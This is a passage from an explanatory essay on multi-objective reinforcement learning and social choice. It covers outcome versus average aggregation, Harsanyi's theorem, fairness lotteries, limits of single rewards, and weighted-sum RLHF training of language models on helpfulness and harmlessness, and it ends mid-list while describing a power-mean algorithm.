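| TI with probability 0.65, II otherwise | 10 or 22 | 55% |

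DI now comes first (the four policies missing from the table do no better than 85%). The mixture that beat it on average success and average time does much worse, because every mission under the mixture is either a TI mission or an II mission, and the II missions are always late. In general, if a mixture uses one policy with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, its score is

p · E[f(v) under the first policy] + (1 − p) · E[f(v) under the second]

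This can't exceed the higher of the two scores. An agent that aggregates outcomes therefore never needs to randomise between policies, and the convexity argument against the 2018 claim doesn't apply to such an agent. DI is the best policy for this customer even though no weighted sum of average success and average time selects it.

### What the agent has to remember

Because of the deadline, the courier's best action at the second planet depends on how much time it has left. If it flew direct on the way out, it has 12 units left and should return by the safe indirect route. If it took the indirect route out, it has only 6 left and must teleport.

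Rewards already received have the same effect in the earlier example from Roijers and colleagues. The agent has already received either (5, 0) or (3, 3), with equal probability, and chooses whether to add (4, 4) or (0, 5). The table shows the scores of four policies using the lower of the two objectives, with this rule applied first to the averages and then to each outcome.

| What the agent does | Averages first | Each outcome first |
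|---|---|---|
| Adds (0, 5) to (5, 0), and (4, 4) to (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Always adds (4, 4) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always adds (0, 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 6 | 4.75 |

The coin toss leads to four equally likely totals. Their lower scores are 4, 5, 7 and 3, which average 4.75. To score 6 when each outcome is scored separately, the agent has to know what it has already collected.

The standard solution is to add the rewards received so far to the agent's *state*, the description of the situation it uses to choose actions. "At the second planet, 6 units used" and "at the second planet, 12 units used" then become different states with separate estimates.

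Vamplew and colleagues tested the value of this memory in Deep Sea Treasure, with a limit of 16 steps. The best policy fetches the treasure worth 50 in 14 steps. An agent that took account of the steps already used learned this policy. An agent that ignored them kept heading for treasures too far away. When it found that this broke the limit, it settled for one of the low-value treasures near the start.

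To keep the number of states manageable, designers can group similar totals together, at the price of some accuracy.

An agent that aggregates averages may need to keep a different record. In another of Vamplew and colleagues' examples, the agent first receives either (1, 0) or (3, 0), with equal probability, and then chooses among five actions, A to E. Its goal is to get at least 4.4 on the first objective and, subject to that, as much as possible on the second.

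| What the agent does | Average result | Runs that reach 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| E after a reward of 1, A after a reward of 3 | (4.6, 5) | All |
| Always C | (4.5, 6) | Half |
| A or D, by a fair coin toss | (4.4, 7.5) | Half |

If every run must reach 4.4, the agent should adapt its choices to what has happened so far, as in the first row. If only the average must reach 4.4, the coin toss is the best of these three policies. If the average matters but the agent has to behave the same way every time, it should always choose C.

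To learn to choose C, the agent records the average first reward, (2, 0), instead of the reward it received. This worked in 19 of 20 runs. In the remaining run, unlucky rewards lowered the estimated average to 1.89, so C seemed to miss the threshold and the agent chose D.

### What a single reward can express

Because aggregating outcomes is a form of expected utility maximisation, a designer can express it as a single reward: the agent receives nothing until the end of the run and then f of the total. With past rewards in the state, the agent can learn from this by ordinary Q-learning, because it can safely consider each branch separately:

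E[f(v)] = P(arrives) · E[f(v) | arrives] + P(fails) · E[f(v) | fails]

Whatever the courier does after arriving affects only the first term, so the best choice there is also best for the whole mission. The quantity f(E[v]) doesn't split this way unless f is linear, which is why the courier with the 88% rule went wrong at the second planet.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley note in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that giving a reward only at the end makes learning slow because the feedback is sparse. They also argue that if the agent must keep track of its score on each objective anyway, it might as well learn from those scores directly.

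No single reward can express the aggregation of averages in general. Under the 88% rule, a mixture of 80% TI and 20% II ranks above both TI, which is too unreliable, and II, which is slower. But an agent that maximises the expected total of a single reward values a mixture at the weighted average of its components' values, so it can never rank the mixture above both of them. The reward hypothesis, which Roijers and colleagues quote from Richard Sutton, holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The 88% rule is a counterexample if an agent's goals may include rules about averages. Someone who accepts the standard axioms of rational choice can answer that such rules are not reasonable goals, since ranking a mixture above both of its components violates the independence axiom.

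A single reward may still lead to the right deterministic policy. The deadline reward and the 88% rule both select DI, but they differ on other policies. For example, ID meets the 88% requirement but never meets the deadline.

### One journey or many

Vamplew and colleagues recommend aggregating outcomes when a patient will have only one course of treatment, and aggregating averages when a factory makes several products and has plenty of storage. The factory can make one product today and another tomorrow, and use its stored stock to even out the supply.

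But repetition alone doesn't justify averaging. A hospital may give the same treatment to thousands of patients, but one patient's cure doesn't compensate another for severe side effects. Averages are appropriate when the same person or organisation bears all the results and good results can make up for bad ones. A courier company with a large fleet might reasonably require 88% of its missions to succeed. But if one ship is carrying the only supply of a medicine, its owner should decide how bad failure and delay would be, and maximise expected utility for that mission.

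Some decisions depend on both the average and the single outcomes. A fishing company may care mainly about its average catch, but very large catches exceed its storage and very small ones leave customers without fish. Vamplew and colleagues suggest maximising f of the averages while limiting the variation between runs. In Deep Sea Treasure, alternating between the nearest and farthest treasures collects an average of 62.5 in 10 steps. Alternating between the treasures worth 3 and 50 collects an average of only 26.5 in 9.5 steps, but an operator who needs steadier results might prefer it.

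## One indivisible good and two people: is non-linear aggregation rational?

A hospital or a courier company may want an option that no weighted sum selects. Economists have long argued over whether it is rational to want one, usually when the objectives are the interests of different people. Diamond gave a famous example in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Two people have equal claims to an indivisible good, and someone else must either give it to one of them outright or toss a coin. Machina retells the example in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin.

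Suppose the treat has a utility of 1 for each child and getting nothing has a utility of 0. The mother can bring about (1, 0), (0, 1) or, by tossing a fair coin, an average of (0.5, 0.5). To test the aggregation rules, suppose she also has two biscuits, and each child is indifferent between a biscuit and a 45% chance of the treat. Giving each child a biscuit instead of giving out the treat is a compromise that yields (0.45, 0.45) for certain.

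| Option | Average utilities | Sum, equal weights | Lower of the two averages | Average of the lower utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat to Abigail | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat to Benjamin | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Biscuits | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No weights select the biscuits, just as none select the traveller's tram. If the weights add up to 1, the biscuits always total 0.45 and one of the gifts totals at least 0.5. The coin toss ties with an outright gift when the weights are equal, as happens to any mixture on a flat part of the front, and loses to one of the gifts when they are unequal.

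A mother who averages each child's utility over the possible outcomes and judges options by the lower average tosses the coin. If she instead takes the lower utility in each outcome and then averages, she gives out the biscuits, because the coin always leaves one child with nothing. Yet both children would prefer the toss, which gives each a 50% chance of the treat, to biscuits they value the same as a 45% chance.

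### The independence axiom

Strictly preferring the coin toss to either gift violates the *independence axiom*, a central condition of the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The axiom concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, state it for all lotteries p, q and r and every probability α above 0:

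p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r

Here αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that leads to p with probability α and to r otherwise. Applied to the treat, the axiom works like this:

1. The mother is indifferent between p, giving the treat to Abigail, and q, giving it to Benjamin.
2. Let r be the same as q, and let α be ½. Half p and half r is then the coin toss, while half q and half r is a certain gift to Benjamin.
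3. By the axiom, she must be indifferent between the coin toss and the gift to Benjamin.

The axiom is attractive because r occurs only when p and q do not, so r seems irrelevant to the choice between them. Epstein and Segal contrast lotteries with meals. Someone who is indifferent between a bottle of wine and a steak may well prefer some of each, since the two go together. A lottery over wine and steak yields only one of them, so this reason for preferring a mixture doesn't apply to lotteries.

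### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued from this axiom that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
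- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

In the example, "society" is the mother. The proof shows that her utility function can only be a weighted sum of the children's utilities, plus a constant:

1. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries that give each child the same average utility have the same value for her. That value is therefore some function W of the list u of the children's averages.
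2. Take a lottery that leads to p with probability α and to q otherwise. The children's averages are αu(p) + (1 − α)u(q), because they are expected utility maximisers.
3. The mother is one as well, so the lottery's value for her is αW(u(p)) + (1 − α)W(u(q)).
4. Together, these steps give W(αu + (1 − α)u′) = αW(u) + (1 − α)W(u′) for any attainable u and u′. On a convex set, only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.

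Epstein and Segal note that Harsanyi's own proof was incomplete and that later authors supplied rigorous ones. They also report a version with a stronger third premise, that society prefers a lottery whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. All the weights can then be positive, but they need not be equal. Equal weights require the further assumption that the children count equally and that their utilities share a common scale.

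The premises imply that the mother must prefer the coin toss to the biscuits. Let her utility be 1 if either child gets the treat and 0 if neither does, so that the coin toss is worth 1. Suppose she first runs a 10% risk of dropping the treat down the drain and tosses the coin only if the treat survives. Each child then has a 45% chance of the treat, which both consider exactly as good as a biscuit. By Pareto indifference, the mother must also be indifferent between this procedure and the biscuits. The procedure is worth 0.9 to her, so the biscuits are also worth 0.9, which is less than the coin toss.

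### What each non-linear rule gives up

If the children satisfy the axioms, a mother whose ranking matches no weighted sum must break one of the other two premises. Judging by the lower average satisfies Pareto indifference, because it depends only on the children's averages. It breaks independence by ranking the coin toss above two gifts that tie.

Averaging the lower utility satisfies independence, since it is expected utility maximisation with the lower of the two utilities as the utility function. It violates both versions of the Pareto premise. The biscuits score 0.45 and the risky procedure with the drain scores 0, although each child is indifferent between them. The biscuits also rank above the coin toss, although both children prefer the toss.

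How serious this is depends on what the objectives represent. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes the Pareto premise as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that moral evaluation depends only on how good things are for individuals. A parent may have reason to respect children's preferences between lotteries, but objectives such as speed and thrift have no preferences to respect. Bacchus and Grove's agent, for example, cared whether health and wealth occurred together, which overrode nobody's wishes. When the objectives are features of one decision-maker's outcomes, Harsanyi's theorem gives little reason to use a linear rule. A robot that serves several patients, with one objective for each patient, is much closer to the mother's position.

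Even the mother has some reason to choose the biscuits. Both children want the coin toss only because neither knows who will lose, whereas she already knows that one of them will end up with nothing. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between applying the Pareto principle *ex ante*, to people's preferences before the uncertainty is resolved, and *ex post*, to their preferences afterwards. After the toss the children no longer agree, because the winner is glad it took place and the loser would rather have had a biscuit.

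Agreement beforehand carries even less weight when people disagree about the facts. Suppose the coin is bent, and Abigail is 90% sure that it will land heads while Benjamin is 90% sure of tails. If heads wins the treat for Abigail and tails wins it for Benjamin, each values the toss at 0.9. Both would prefer the toss to an option that gives each of them 0.8 for certain, though at most one of them can be right about the coin. Mongin and Pivato stress that Harsanyi's results do not extend well to Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which people assign their own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato regard this as a challenge to any use of Harsanyi's theorems, because economists treat Savage's version as the standard one.

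Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report Amartya Sen's criticism that Harsanyi's results, although first hailed as pathbreaking contributions to social ethics, had hardly any bearing on it. One difficulty is that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes a person's choices between gambles, and need not be proportional to how well off the person is. Suppose each child's utility is the square root of the child's wellbeing. Giving both children a wellbeing of 0.36 then produces a total utility of 1.2 and a total wellbeing of 0.72, while giving one child 1 and the other 0 makes both totals 1. A rule that adds up utilities therefore ranks the equal outcome higher despite its lower total wellbeing, so the rule is linear in utility but non-linear in wellbeing.

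### Diamond's objection

Diamond accepted that individuals might satisfy the independence axiom but denied that society should. The axiom requires the mother to be indifferent between the coin toss and an outright gift because one child gets the treat either way. Diamond objected that only the toss gives each child a fair chance.

Many institutions act on this intuition. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have drawn lots, because lots put people with equal rights on an equal footing and because they guard against partiality. Only the first reason requires having a chance to matter in its own right. The second is compatible with expected utility theory, since a lottery that prevents corruption leads to better outcomes.

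Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, try to make sense of it by suggesting that chances of a good have diminishing marginal value. A 50% chance of the treat is then worth more than half as much as the treat itself, so a 50% chance for each person is worth more than certainty for one and no chance for the other.

We can keep both the fairness and the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. If "Benjamin gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Benjamin gets the treat because his mother picked him", the mother can prefer the first without violating independence. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes or drop the axiom. Redescribing them also lets a weighted sum select the coin toss. If "both children had an equal chance" is a third objective, equal weights on the children and any positive weight on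 the new objective put the toss first. But if we may add any feature of the procedure to the outcome, independence rules out very little.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, rejected these arguments, replying to Diamond and Sen that anyone who wants a more egalitarian rule should give up Harsanyi's individualistic premise rather than the axioms of rational choice under risk. On his view, a mother in the example who dislikes inequality should choose the biscuits, not the coin. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, called those axioms "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions".

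Epstein and Segal show that giving up independence does not mean giving up all structure. They replace it with a weaker axiom: if society is indifferent between p and q, it is also indifferent between any mixture of them and the same mixture with the probabilities swapped. They add that society strictly prefers a fair toss between two equally good lotteries when the people affected disagree about which is better. With a strong Pareto condition and continuity, these axioms make social welfare a quadratic function of average utilities. For two people whom society treats alike, an example is

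W = λ(u1² + u2²) + 2u1u2, with λ at least 0 and less than 1

An outright gift then scores λ, the coin toss 0.5(1 + λ) and the biscuits 0.405(1 + λ). The coin toss always ranks first, and the biscuits beat an outright gift if λ is below about 0.68. As λ approaches 1, W approaches the square of the total, which ranks options as an equally weighted sum does. The mother can therefore use λ to adjust how much she cares about inequality, without adopting a rule as extreme as the lower average.

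### Why not toss again?

Machina uses the mother and her treat to examine what happens after the toss. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to confirm that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. Abigail wins, but as their mother is about to hand over the treat, Benjamin reminds her of what she said and demands another toss. If she agrees, the next loser can make the same demand, and nobody ever gets the treat.

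This is the charge of *dynamic inconsistency*, that people who violate independence make plans they later want to abandon, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. A small change to the example shows how this can do harm. Suppose the treat is an ice cream that loses 1% of its remaining utility with every toss. A mother who judges by the lower of the two children's averages, and who starts afresh after each toss, will keep tossing, because giving the ice cream to the winner scores 0. After ten tosses, an eleventh would give each child only 0.448 on average, so she gives out the biscuits instead. Each child gets 0.45, but would have got 0.495 on average if she had honoured the first toss.

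Bradley and Stefánsson trace the inconsistency to two assumptions. *Consequentialism*, in decision theory, means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Reduction* means that an agent values a plan exactly as it would a single lottery with the same results. Under reduction, the mother plans to toss once and honour the result, but under consequentialism she treats the situation after the toss as if no toss had taken place.

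Machina rejects consequentialism. The mother in his example tells Benjamin that he had his chance. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's argument that consequentialism is essentially a dynamic version of "the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject", so an argument that relies on it assumes what it needs to prove.

The mother's own rule supports her refusal if she applies it to the whole procedure. If she tosses again whenever Abigail wins the first toss, Benjamin's overall chance is three-quarters and Abigail's is one-quarter. The lower average is then 0.25, instead of 0.5 for a single toss. Epstein and Segal turn this into a general method. Suppose the agent has reached one branch of a plan, which had probability α, and must choose between r and s. It should compare

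αr + (1 − α)q with αs + (1 − α)q

where q is what would have happened on the other branch. The courier with the 88% rule needed to make the same kind of comparison at the second planet.

They give an example in which the inconsistency is about money. Two people can share two units of money, but only one of them can have the single unit of health. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3 in total. Society multiplies the two people's average utilities.

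| Plan | Winner's utility | Loser's utility | Each person's average | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss for health, one unit of money each | 12 | 2 | 7 | 49 |
| Toss for health, all the money to the loser | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 42.25 |

Before the toss, splitting the money equally is better for both people. After it, a planner who multiplies only the utilities that are still possible gets 12 × 2 = 24 for the equal split and 10 × 3 = 30 for giving the loser all the money, and so abandons the equal split. A planner who also counts the other outcome of the toss adds the utility each person would have had in it, 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser, before multiplying. The equal split then scores 14 × 14 = 196 and the alternative 12 × 15 = 180, so this planner keeps the equal split.

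Bradley and Stefánsson use a case involving three people to argue that a branch that didn't occur can still give a reason for a decision now. The decision-maker can give a good to the first person or, at a small loss, toss a coin between the other two. Even after the coin has landed, giving the good to the first person avoids the loss. A short-sighted decision-maker therefore tosses the coin and ignores the result, and one who foresees this doesn't toss. But if a half chance of getting the good is itself a benefit, ignoring the result takes that benefit away from the two people who received it. A decision-maker who cares about those chances therefore has a reason to follow the result even after the toss.

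The same reasoning applies to another of Harsanyi's objections, which Epstein and Segal discuss. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people think fairness requires reshuffling everyone's genes by genetic engineering. Epstein and Segal reply that if nature has already held a fair draw, another draw is a second toss and may make things worse.

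This defence does not cover every non-linear rule. Bradley and Stefánsson apply the same test to Maurice Allais's well-known choices, in which people give up a good chance of a larger prize to remove the last 1% risk of winning nothing, but don't make the same trade when they will probably win nothing anyway. Someone who wants to eliminate a risk can do so now, whatever risks have already passed, so they have no similar reason to stick to an earlier plan. Bradley and Stefánsson instead defend these choices by rejecting reduction, arguing that such a person may reasonably value a plan differently depending on when the uncertainty ends. Whether a designer can justify a non-linear rule on averages therefore depends on the reason for the rule. Protecting fair chances gives the agent a reason to honour past lotteries, but a dislike of risk may not.

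### What a single reward can express

A similar theorem holds in reinforcement learning. Suppose a rule ranks all of an agent's policies by combining the average totals of several objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward depending only on the current state and action can give the same ranking only if some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too.

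The proof uses the fact that a policy's average total is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The rule depends only on the objectives' averages, so two policies with the same averages must earn the same single reward. If a linear quantity can't change while several other linear quantities stay fixed, it must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

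Skalse and Abate compare this with Harsanyi's theorem. The possible runs correspond to outcomes, the objectives to people, and the single reward to society's utility. An agent that maximises an expected total automatically satisfies independence. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle the matter by itself, because there may be infinitely many runs and the agent can bring about only some of the lotteries over them. The weights may also be negative, since Skalse and Abate do not require the rule to favour improvements on every objective.

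This example shows how rules fail the test. A machine hands out one treat a day, to Abigail with probability x and to Benjamin otherwise, so on average Abigail gets x treats a day and Benjamin gets 1 − x. If a single reward equals a when Abigail gets the treat and b when Benjamin does, the average reward is ax + b(1 − x), which is a straight line in x.

- *Maximin*, which judges policies by the lower average, ranks x = 0.5 first and gets steadily worse in both directions. No straight line has a peak in the middle.
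- A *constraint*, such as "at least 30% for Abigail, then as much as possible for Benjamin", has its peak at x = 0.3 and fails for the same reason.
- A *lexicographic* rule puts Abigail first and uses Benjamin's average only to break ties. In this example a single reward can express it, because more for Abigail always means less for Benjamin and no ties arise. Suppose the machine may also keep the treat, for a reward of 0. Any increase in Abigail's chance, however tiny, must then outweigh a certain treat for Benjamin, so b can't be positive. But b has to be positive to break ties in his favour.

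Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can express maximin only if one objective has the lowest average under every policy. It can express the constraint only if the threshold makes no difference or both objectives rank the policies identically. It cannot express the lexicographic rule if two of the objectives vary between policies and rank them neither identically nor in exactly opposite orders.

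Their intuitive explanation is that a maximin agent's best action may depend on what it has already collected, whereas for a single reward some policy without memory is always optimal. That explanation fits a rule applied to each run, but the theorem applies its rule to averages. The obstacle there is the same as for the courier's 88% rule, namely that under a single reward, a mixture can't rank above all the options it mixes.

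A second theorem applies when two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5. Their totals then differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant. So no reward on states and actions can have a total that equals, for example, the logarithm of another reward's total in every conceivable run. This limit doesn't apply to the courier's deadline reward because the courier's state includes the time it has used. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a related exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible history. They give it little weight because the designer would have to know the environment in detail.

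These theorems are about ranking every policy. Skalse and Abate remark that the problem becomes trivial if the designer wants only one particular policy to come first, provided that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A reward of 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other makes it the only optimal policy. This does not work for a randomised policy, because whenever one is optimal, each of the actions it mixes is optimal too. For example, no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" the only optimal policy.

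For the care robot, such a reward would select the moderate action a4, but it would give all four alternatives the same score of −1. Skalse and Abate prefer to ask about whole rankings because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. A robot that has not learned to choose a4 could not learn from this reward whether reminding the patient twice is better than standing over the patient until each dose is gone.

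## A language model trained on several rewards

A chatbot should be helpful and harmless, but these goals conflict for some requests. The language model behind it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The model's policy is therefore a probability distribution over whole answers.

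Developers commonly adjust a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. With separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each answer has a value vector made up of its two scores. According to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), the dominant practice is to train the language model on a weighted sum of these scores.

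Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model that drifts too far can earn high scores for answers that people would not actually like. The formula in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) allows any measure of drift. With KL divergence, the usual choice, training maximises

Σ wi · E[ri] − β · KL(π, πref)

Here ri is the score from reward model i, π is the policy and πref is the starting model. KL is zero when π and πref give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. The number β sets how strongly KL is penalized.

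Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock, and the model has three possible answers. In this made-up example, full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a general explanation of how locks work scores 0.4 on both. The starting model gives each answer a third of the time. Under the best policy for given weights w, the probability of an answer with scores r is proportional to its starting probability times exp(w·r/β). The table uses β = 0.1.

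| Weight on helpfulness | Full instructions | Refusal | General explanation | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 23% | 63% | 14% | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.55 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 0.68 | 0.29 |

If the model had to give one fixed answer, the general explanation would be like the tram, a compromise that no weighted sum selects. But the middle row scores higher on average than the general explanation on both objectives.

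### Why suitable weights exist

We first ignore the penalty. If the model can produce any probabilities over answers, it can produce every mixture of two policies, so the average rewards it can attain form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal point in that set therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the average rewards, by the supporting hyperplane argument.

The penalty is not an average of rewards, so it needs a separate step. One can subtract it from each objective, which gives the penalised score Ji = E[ri] − β · KL. The KL divergence of a mixture is never more than the average of its components' divergences. For two policies mixed with probabilities p and 1 − p, therefore,

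Ji(mixture) ≥ p · Ji(first policy) + (1 − p) · Ji(second policy)

In the lock example, always giving instructions has penalised scores of (0.89, −0.11), and always refusing has (−0.11, 0.89). The midpoint of these scores is (0.39, 0.39), but an even mixture of the two policies scores (0.46, 0.46) because it is closer to the starting model. The front can bulge outwards between two policies but never curves inwards, so the hyperplane argument still holds.

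The KL penalty also breaks the ties that kept weighted sums from selecting one particular mixture of A and B in White's example. Each set of weights then has exactly one best policy, and a designer can select any trade-off on the front by choosing the corresponding weights.

The right weights may still be hard to find. In the table, moving the weight from 0.45 to 0.55 more than doubles average helpfulness. If β were 0.01, a weight of 0.51 would already produce full instructions 88% of the time. *SURF* (2026) addresses this problem by choosing weights whose solutions cover the front evenly.

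*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the convexity result for a single language model that takes the user's weights as an input. If the model can represent every probability distribution over answers, and training finds the best policy for every set of weights, then both weighted sums and Chebyshev aggregation recover the whole Pareto front. Zhong and colleagues call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which is optimistic. They tested up to ten objectives and report convex fronts, as the theory predicts, but most of those runs used weighted sums, which would tend to produce a convex front even if the true one were not convex.

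The results above concern average scores. If a company instead judges each answer by the lower of its two scores, instructions and refusals both get 0 and the general explanation gets 0.4. Training on that lower score with β = 0.1 makes the model give the general explanation 96% of the time, while no weighted sum of the two rewards makes it the most common answer. So the non-linear rule does select something new for someone who cares about each answer rather than the average.

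Weighted sums can again miss some answers when a system has to pick one from a finite list. *DARC* (2026) describes a method that picks the candidate answer people would disagree about least, subject to a minimum estimated value. The paper's proof that a weighted sum would choose the same answer covers only supported answers.

### What "provably" depends on

Several papers on language models state that weighted sums provably miss part of the Pareto front. The mathematics is sound, but each claim depends on an assumption that is inconsistent with the convexity argument.

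Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights provably fail on non-convex fronts. They cite surveys by Roijers, Hayes and their colleagues, in which such fronts arise if policies must be deterministic. For language models, which are not deterministic, they add that the mapping from the network's parameters to its average scores is highly non-linear and non-convex.

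That is true of the path training takes, but it doesn't determine the shape of the front. Suppose a model with one parameter θ gives instructions with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and refuses otherwise. Average helpfulness is an S-shaped function of θ, but the attainable averages are (p, 1 − p), which lie on a straight line. The front can curve inwards only if the network cannot represent some mixtures of policies.

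*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) claims that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one". This holds if the weights are fixed in advance, but the paper's own method reaches such policies by adjusting the weights.

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) make the claim in *Harmony Harness* about the software around a language model, where a developer chooses one version to deploy. Versions of a program are separate points, like the care robot's actions, so the front could have gaps. Yu and colleagues checked whether it does, which they describe as an empirical question.

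A footnote in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) states that weighted sums recover the full Pareto front when it is convex. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* attributes the faults of weighted sums to rewards on different scales, poorly calibrated reward models and training signals that interfere with one another. Those faults would remain even if suitable weights existed for every trade-off.

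### Networks that are too small

A real network has limited capacity, so it can't represent every policy. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies the effect of limited capacity in a very simple case, a two-layer linear network that learns several prediction tasks. The tasks share the first layer, and each has its own output. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit every task as well as any linear predictor could. The Pareto front is then a single point, which any weights select. With fewer units, improving the fit on one task can worsen it on another.

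Suppose there are three tasks and one shared unit, and the patterns the network has to predict have a pairwise correlation of −0.3. The table, calculated from Hu and colleagues' equations, shows how much of each pattern three possible networks capture, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours task 1 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Ignores task 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.30 |
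| Balanced | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.04 |

The balanced network is Pareto-optimal, but no weights select it. For any weights that add up to 1, it scores 0.35 and some other network scores at least 0.43. Hu and colleagues explain this geometrically. With one shared unit and three tasks, the attainable scores form four curved surfaces, and the balanced solution sits in a valley where three of them meet. With one shared unit, this can't happen when the whole front lies on a single surface. They prove that the front lies on a single surface exactly when one can reverse the signs of some patterns so that no pair is negatively correlated.

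Hu and colleagues point out that randomising helps here too. Choosing at random among three networks, each favouring a different task, captures 0.43 of every pattern on average, but it requires storing and running all three networks.

A year earlier, the evidence had seemed to favour plain sums. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared adding up the tasks' losses with several specialised optimisers, which adjust the tasks' training signals to stop them from conflicting. Combined with standard techniques for regularising and stabilising training, the plain sum matched or beat these optimisers in popular supervised and reinforcement learning tests. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of the optimisers work partly as regularisers, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Hu and colleagues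 cite two more studies from 2022 with similar results.

Kurin and colleagues asked which method performs better in practice, while Hu and colleagues asked whether every trade-off has weights that select it. If a network is large enough to do all its tasks well, there are few trade-offs for a weighted sum to miss. It is unclear how close today's language models are to that condition, since they have billions of parameters but must also handle a wide variety of prompts.

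### Training that stops short

Even a large enough network may not reach the policy with the highest weighted sum of rewards. Training changes the parameters in small steps and can stall at a *Pareto-stationary* point, where the objectives' training signals cancel out under some set of weights. For smooth objectives without further constraints, every Pareto-optimal solution is Pareto-stationary, but so are some poor solutions. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves only that its method, PAMA, reaches a Pareto-stationary point. Lu, Wang and colleagues reimplemented PAMA and used it to train a model on mathematics problems. The model answered about 36% correctly, compared with about 83% for a model trained with fixed weights and the same learning algorithm.

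In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own answers, so training can do little to reinforce the best answer if the model almost never produces it. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives sufficient conditions for training on a combined score to converge. These conditions are harder to meet when the model starts with a low probability of giving the best answer, so the same rewards and weights can work for one model and fail for another.

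### A non-linear rule that works by finding weights

Xiong and Singh's method shows how closely non-linear and linear aggregation can be related. They combine positive scores r1, r2 and so on with a *power mean*:

(Σ αi · ri^p)^(1/p), with p at most 1

The α's are importance weights that add up to 1. At p = 1 the power mean is a weighted sum. As p falls, the lowest score matters more, and at p = −∞ only the lowest score counts. The table uses equal importance weights to compare an uneven pair of scores with an even pair.

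| p | Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 | Scores of 0.45 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0 (geometric mean, as a limit) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Xiong and Singh first define the power mean for the scores of a single answer, which would aggregate outcomes. But their algorithm subtracts the drift penalty from each of the model's average scores, then takes the power mean of the results. The convexity argument therefore covers the problem their algorithm solves.

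They begin by choosing a level c and defining a *target set*, which contains every list of scores whose power mean is at least c. Because p is at most 1, this set is convex. The aim is to bring the model's average scores as close to the set as possible. If c is the highest level that any policy can attain, a policy that reaches the set is also the best policy under the power mean. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

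1. Train a policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, using the current weights.
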